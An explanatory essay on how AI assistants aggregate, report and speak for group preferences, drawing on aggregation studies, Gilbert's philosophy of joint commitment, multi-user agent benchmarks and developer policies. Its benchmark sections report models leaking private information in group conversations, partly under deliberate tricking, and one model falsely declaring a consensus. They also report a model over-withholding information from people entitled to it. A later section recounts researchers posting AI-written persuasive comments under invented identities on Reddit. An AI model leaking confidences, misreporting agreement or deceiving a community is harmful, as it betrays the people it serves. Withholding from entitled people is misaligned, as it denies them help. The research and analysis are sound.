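People who ask an AI assistant where to eat together rarely say how it should combine their wishes. *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (2025) compared language models' group recommendations with several standard rules for combining preferences. The recommendations weren't random, but the rule they most resembled varied by model. Only Gemma 3's came closest to the "most pleasure" rule, which scores each option by its highest rating from any member.

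A related study, *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (2025), tested whether models could find the right answer when told which rule to use. Models could do this by 2026, at least in simple cases. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus on choices between five options for two people. The models chose correctly in all 1,500 trials when told to pick the option with either the highest total or the highest minimum.

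When the two rules disagreed, models given no instructions made a single recommendation 93 to 98 percent of the time, without first asking how to weigh the two people's wishes. If the users said they wanted to decide that themselves, the models almost always explained the alternatives and asked.

When users told the models to choose a reasonable method, the models chose different ones. In one case, the two people rated one option 1 and 9, and the other option 4 and 4. GPT and Qwen recommended the first, which has the higher total. Claude recommended the second, which is better for the less happy person. Across 600 such conflicts based on real film ratings, Qwen recommended the option with the higher total 86 percent of the time, GPT 58 percent and Claude 40 percent.

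Asking a model exactly the same question again also changed its recommendation in 8 to 20 percent of cases, depending on the model. Two friends who didn't like the answer could therefore ask again and might get a different one. To prevent this, whoever has the authority to choose the rule should state it in the request, for example, "Pick the place with the highest total, but leave out anything that one of us rated below 4."

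Du used pairs of ratings rather than people making a decision together, and the film ratings came from users who had rated the films separately. The results therefore can't show whether a model would treat a couple differently from two members of a forum, or whether it should.

### Which methods have been tried on which groups?

None of these studies compared identity groups with bond groups. Gartrell and colleagues came closest by comparing people with strong and weak ties. The table separates what researchers tested from what an assistant would have to assume.

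| Method | What researchers tested it on | What is still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Voting on each other's statements | A sample of American adults | That it suits a forum with its own history and regulars |
| AI-written group statements | Small groups that researchers put together | That a forum would follow the statement, or that friends would want one |
| Deciding in advance whether to vote on conditions or outcomes | The dilemma is a logical result and needs no test | That identity groups will prefer to vote on conditions |
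| Adding concern for friends | Simulated people | That real friends' concern fits a set of fixed weights |
| Choosing a rule by closeness | Ten groups of students, from couples to near-strangers | That it works for larger circles of friends, or for any identity group |
| Naming the rule for a language model | Ratings from pairs of people | That the model copes as well with five friends who answer in words |

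## How should an assistant speak for a group?

Suppose a photography magazine asks the film forum's assistant whether the community accepts retouched scans, and a campsite asks the friends' assistant whether the group would take a smaller pitch. Even if both assistants have polled every member and counted the answers correctly, it isn't obvious that either may reply with "we".

### What entitles anyone to say "we want"?

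On the simplest view, "we want to camp" summarises what each member wants. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert calls such accounts *summative* in *Modelling collective belief* (1987). She was writing mainly about beliefs. On a summative account, a group believes something only if most of its members do. If the same test applies to wants, the friends want the cottage because three of the five prefer it, regardless of what Maya has booked.

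Gilbert thinks that people who say a group holds a view usually mean that its members have jointly accepted it as the group's view. Groups can have preferences in a similar sense. In a later article, Gilbert points out that "We want to win" needn't be short for "We all want to win". Gilbert says social choice theory, the study of rules for combining people's preferences, tends to ignore this sense of group preference.

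Gilbert came to base this account on *joint commitment*, in which people commit themselves together to pursue a goal "as a body". According to *Joint Commitment*, a review of one of Gilbert's books in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Gilbert's favourite examples are small, such as two people walking together or painting a room. But Gilbert also applies the idea to large populations that support political institutions over long periods.

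A joint commitment is more than a set of matching decisions. Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, argues that people who act together have obligations to each other, and that none of them may drop out early without the others' agreement. If the five friends had each decided separately to go camping, any of them could have changed their mind without wronging anyone. Because they agreed to let Maya choose, a friend who wanted a cottage should ask the others before booking one for himself.

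The friends' assistant could therefore truthfully say "Most of us would prefer a cottage" or "We're camping". The campsite's staff need the second answer because they are asking what the group will do. A company studying what friends enjoy on holiday would need the first.

The forum has a charter and moderators, so it's easier to tell who may speak for it. If members agreed when they registered to let the moderators settle the rules, then on Gilbert's account the moderators' decision could count as the forum's. This inference is generous, since many people accept such terms without reading them. Even members who did accept the moderators' authority probably accepted it only over what people may post. The assistant could tell the magazine, "We allow retouched scans only in their own section," but it couldn't add "because we don't like them" on the basis of the charter, since agreeing to let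 moderators set the rules doesn't show what members like.

The friends have no charter and hardly need one, because five people can agree on something in a minute. It is harder for the assistant to tell whether they have agreed. Five messages saying "I'm happy with anything" could mean that everyone agrees to go wherever Maya likes, or that each person is waiting for someone else to object.

*On Acting Because of a Joint Commitment*, a 2015 article, argues that Gilbert's account of joint commitment requires the "obliteration" of individual preferences. That seems a poor description of the friends, since the three who preferred the cottage still do and may say so next year. The assistant should keep a record of what they wanted even after the group has decided.

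*Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* (2015) discusses a different worry, that people who commit themselves to believing something as a body may not genuinely believe it. Similarly, five people could commit themselves to acting like a group that wants to camp when none of them wants to. An assistant can avoid this dispute by writing "We've agreed to camp" instead of "We want to camp", because the first is true whether or not a group can literally want anything.

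### When moderators and members disagree

A forum's moderators may have the authority to speak for it without sharing its members' opinions. *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023) compared the views of moderators and users on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users strongly supported the forum's rules but were much less supportive of how moderators applied them.

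The estimated correlation between the community's opinion and the moderators' decisions ranged from 0.14 to 0.45, depending on the rule. Squaring these values shows that the two measures shared between about 2 and 20 percent of their variation. The correlations were only slightly higher when the researchers asked users to predict what the moderators would do, so many users didn't know how the moderators applied the rules.

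An assistant that learned from such moderators' decisions would learn to speak for the moderators. The written rules would be a safer basis for saying "we". On the film forum, nearly all members might support "No heavy retouching" and still disagree with many of the removals.

The low correlations don't show that the moderators were wrong. They may know that someone has broken a rule five times before, or they may apply the rules evenly while members are more forgiving of comments they agree with. The study covers just one forum, with unusually extensive rules, so the gap could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

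### The AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView

In April 2025, the moderators of r/ChangeMyView told its users that researchers had been experimenting on them. The forum had 3.8 million users at the time (Ho, 2025). A University of Zurich team had posted AI-written comments from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025 (Willison, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). The team wanted to measure whether AI could change people's minds, and told the moderators only after finishing the experiment.

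The AI tailored some comments to the person it was answering, using details such as age and politics that another model had guessed from that person's old posts. It wrote others to match the community's style and unwritten norms. Some accounts used invented identities. Community Signal's *University of Zurich Researchers Conducted an AI Persuasion Experiment*, an interview with one of the moderators, lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

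BGR, a technology news site, reported that the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI and automated accounts. The moderators complained formally to the researchers' university and demanded that the researchers never publish the results. The researchers replied that its ethics committee had approved the study and that the study could help communities protect themselves against malicious uses of AI. According to *Researchers Secretly Used AI on Reddit Spark Outrage*, the researchers thought these benefits outweighed the harm, but the moderators rejected that argument.

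The university at first stood by its approval, though the lead researcher received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). It then told the news site 404 Media that the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the team had conducted the research. Reddit banned the accounts. Its top lawyer said the company was considering legal action, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports.

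The researchers' defence is partly persuasive, because people who know they are arguing with an AI may respond differently, and malicious users won't identify themselves. But an ethics committee can't consent on behalf of a forum, since it can only decide whether its own researchers may run a study.

The moderators had a better claim to speak for the forum. They could point to a rule that everyone who posts there is supposed to follow, so they didn't have to know what 3.8 million people thought. Koshy and colleagues' finding makes it more likely that members backed the moderators, although people can support a forum's rules in general and still dislike a particular one.

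The case also shows that an AI can imitate a community's norms while breaking its rules. The film forum's members might object strongly to an assistant that posted among them under a human name, however well it wrote. The deception also makes the threads less reliable as evidence of what members think, because later readers may count an invented trauma counsellor as one of them.

### Four ways to report what a group wants

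An assistant that is open about being an AI still has to choose how to present a group's views. Suppose 1,200 of the 2,000 voters in the film forum's poll chose a separate section for retouched scans, 500 wanted a ban and 300 wanted no restrictions.

| Form of answer | The forum on retouched scans | The five friends on the trip |
|---|---|---|
| One voice | "We allow them in a separate section." | "We're camping." |
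| Majority and dissent | "Most voters wanted a separate section, but a sizeable minority wanted a ban." | "Most of us would prefer a cottage, but not everyone." |
| Distribution | "60 percent wanted a separate section, 25 percent a ban and 15 percent no restrictions." | "Three prefer a cottage and two prefer to camp." |
| Attributed views | "Two regulars wrote that retouching defeats the purpose of film. Another disagreed." | "Maya wants to camp, and the others have said they don't mind." |

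Nobody seems to have compared these four forms in real groups of either kind, so what follows is an inference from the research on norms, privacy and honesty.

An assistant can speak for a group in one voice when it reports a decision the group has already made. If the magazine asks what the forum allows, the answer doesn't need to mention who lost the vote. But if the magazine asks what film photographers think of retouching, an answer in one voice leaves out 800 of the 2,000 voters, and it could strengthen some members' mistaken belief that nobody shares their taste.

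An assistant that speaks for the five friends too early can make the decision for them. If it writes "It sounds like we're camping" and all five are too polite to object, they'll go camping because of the assistant's guess. It would be safer to ask, "Has everyone agreed to this?" and wait for all five to answer.

Reporting the dissent along with the majority view protects the forum's minority better, but the assistant has to choose which dissent to mention, because the poll had two minorities who wanted opposite things. "A sizeable minority disagreed" would hide this split, and a reader might assume that all 800 were purists.

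A distribution avoids that choice and is probably the best of the four for describing the forum's tastes. The assistant should include the exact question and mention that 58,000 members didn't vote.

For five friends, a distribution reveals much more. If the result is four to one, the odd one out learns how everyone else answered. If it's three to two, each of the two who wanted to camp knows that one of the other four agrees. Saying "not everyone" reveals a little less than giving the numbers, but the friends will probably guess anyway.

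Saying who holds each view suits the way friends decide, because they care who wants what. "One person would rather not camp" is less useful to them than knowing which friend it is and that he has a bad back. But he may have told the assistant about his back because he didn't want to tell the others. The assistant should ask him what it may pass on and whether it may name him. It could also suggest that he bring it up himself, which would let the friends look after each other.

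Naming commenters does less harm on the forum, where their comments are already public under usernames. It can even correct a false impression by showing that three purists wrote most of the objections. Still, someone who wrote a grumpy comment for other film photographers may not want to see it in a magazine. A few named comments are also weak evidence of what 60,000 people prefer, even if the assistant picks them fairly.

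### Can assistants keep several people apart?

All four forms depend on the assistant remembering who said what and who may hear it. Most assistants work for one person at a time. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of what happens when other people become involved. For example, an assistant may show one person's stored data to another, or treat a bystander's words as the user's own. The review included only studies that identified a risk, so it can't show how often these problems occur.

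Part of the problem is how developers format conversations. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that standard chat formats have a single "user" role. An assistant in the friends' chat would receive all five people's messages under that role, with their names as ordinary text. Yang and colleagues describe what the assistant should do instead as a choice of the best action $a$:

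$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{F}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, U_i(a)$$

Here $U_i(a)$ is how good the action is for user $i$, $w_i$ is that user's priority, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of actions that the rules on authority and privacy permit. The formula doesn't settle entitlement, because somebody has to supply the priorities and the rules. In the experiments, the researchers fixed both in advance.

In tests of 26 models on simulated workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out colleagues' instructions correctly 94.2 percent of the time when the instructions were compatible. When they conflicted and the model had to follow the person with more authority, its accuracy fell to 86.8 percent. Privacy also weakened as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score dropped from 99.7 to 91.1 between the first and tenth rounds, while some simulated users tried to trick it into revealing confidential information.

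Arranging a meeting, the task most like planning the friends' trip, was the hardest. The best model, GLM-5.3, found a time that suited everyone in 80.1 percent of cases. Llama-3-70B, a much older model, once declared a consensus although one participant had explicitly said there was a conflict. An assistant that did this for the friends would be saying "we" before they had all agreed.

The simulated workers had authority levels from 1 to 10. Real friends have no such ranking, and Yang and colleagues don't recommend one for actual use. They think an assistant should use an explicit policy to determine who has authority, based on things like ownership, delegation and consent. People should be able to inspect that policy, and users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions. The forum's charter could serve as its policy, but the friends would have to write one.

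Speaking in front of a group is also riskier than speaking to one person. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) gave models private information about an employee and had them answer a question on that employee's behalf, using 562 invented conversations in teams of 20. In one version, the model replied to the whole team, and in the other, its reply appeared to go to only one colleague. Both versions included a note about who shouldn't receive the sensitive information.

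GPT-5.5 revealed something private in 26.7 percent of the group conversations, compared with 14.2 percent of the one-to-one conversations. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 23.5 and 9.9 percent. Of the seven models, only Llama 3.1 8B leaked less in groups, and the difference was slight. Another language model judged the answers, and the tests involved colleagues; friends might be happy to share more.

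The number of possible mistakes grows quickly with the size of the group. If each of the five friends tells the assistant three private things, it holds 15 facts, each of which may need to be kept from any of the other four friends. That makes 60 pairings of a fact and a person to get right. A message to the shared chat reaches everyone, so the assistant may mention a fact there only if it's suitable for all of them. An assistant that had interviewed all five friends would have more private information to reveal by mistake than the one in the test, which worked for one employee.

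Models can also be too careful. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to the information. If the friends' assistant refused to tell anyone anything, nobody would find out that two of them wanted to camp.

Sometimes it is best for an assistant to stay silent. For *GroupGPT*, Shen, Shen and Huang (2026) collected 2,500 segments of group chat with labels showing whether an assistant should step in. Their system's responses scored 4.72 out of 5, with a language model as the judge. The system also removes private details from messages before sending them to a cloud service. This protects friends in the chat from the company that runs the service, but it doesn't settle what they should be allowed to learn about each other.

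### What developers' documents require

AI developers publish rules for whose instructions an assistant should follow, but most of these rules concern different kinds of people rather than several people of the same kind. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) ranks instructions in five levels, from highest to lowest: fixed "root" rules, OpenAI's system messages, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and guidelines that context can override.

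This ranking could work well for the forum. If its owners put the charter in the developer's instructions, the charter would outrank any member's request. If a member then told the assistant to announce that the community had dropped its rule on retouching, the assistant should decline.

It works less well for the friends, whose instructions would all be at the user level. Under the *Model Spec*, a later message can replace an earlier one at the same level, which makes sense when one person has changed their mind. Applied literally to five people, the rule would mean that if Maya asks for a campsite and someone else then asks for a cottage, the assistant should choose the cottage because that request came second. This is an inference from the general rule, and the *Model Spec* also tells the assistant to ask when the user's intent is unclear.

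If Maya uses the assistant alone and quotes the others' messages, the assistant should treat those messages as information about what the others want, not as instructions. It should also consider what third parties would plausibly want when it interprets Maya's request. But it must not contact any of them on its own initiative to settle a disagreement, even if that might help.

OpenAI updated the document on 18 August 2026. The summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions changes about teenagers, false premises and being clear about the assistant's limits, but none about groups.

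Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is the company's final authority on how its Claude models should behave. It distinguishes three types of "principal", the parties whose instructions Claude should take into account: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users. Anthropic has the highest authority, according to *Understanding Principals*, an online copy of that part of the constitution. The forum's owners could be operators and its members users, but the five friends would probably all be users, so the three types alone don't determine which friend Claude should listen to.

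OpenAI also tried a product for groups like the friends. *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced a pilot on 13 November in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan, and a week later the company said it would offer the chats worldwide. Up to twenty people could join through an invitation link, and ChatGPT replied or stayed quiet depending on the conversation. It didn't use its saved memories of any member in the group or create new ones from the chat.

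That rule would have kept a friend's old conversations about money out of the chat, but when someone added people to an existing conversation, ChatGPT copied it for the group. If a friend had just been working out privately whether he could afford the cottage and then added the others to that conversation, he might have shared his sums with all of them.

The announcement suggested using ChatGPT to find a restaurant that suited everyone's tastes or to act as an "impartial referee" in a friendly debate. It didn't explain how ChatGPT would weigh conflicting tastes. The clearest rule for combining members' needs was that if one person in the chat was under 18, ChatGPT reduced sensitive content for everybody.

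ChatGPT's group chats lasted less than a year. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, users could no longer create or join them from 9 July 2026, and existing chats were to become read-only.

While they lasted, the chats let people write custom instructions for each group. Friends using any assistant with a similar setting could write the policy that the developers' documents leave to them. They might write, "Don't say we've agreed until all five of us have said yes, and don't repeat what one of us tells you privately unless that person says you can." They would also have to decide whether one of them could change the instructions without asking the rest.
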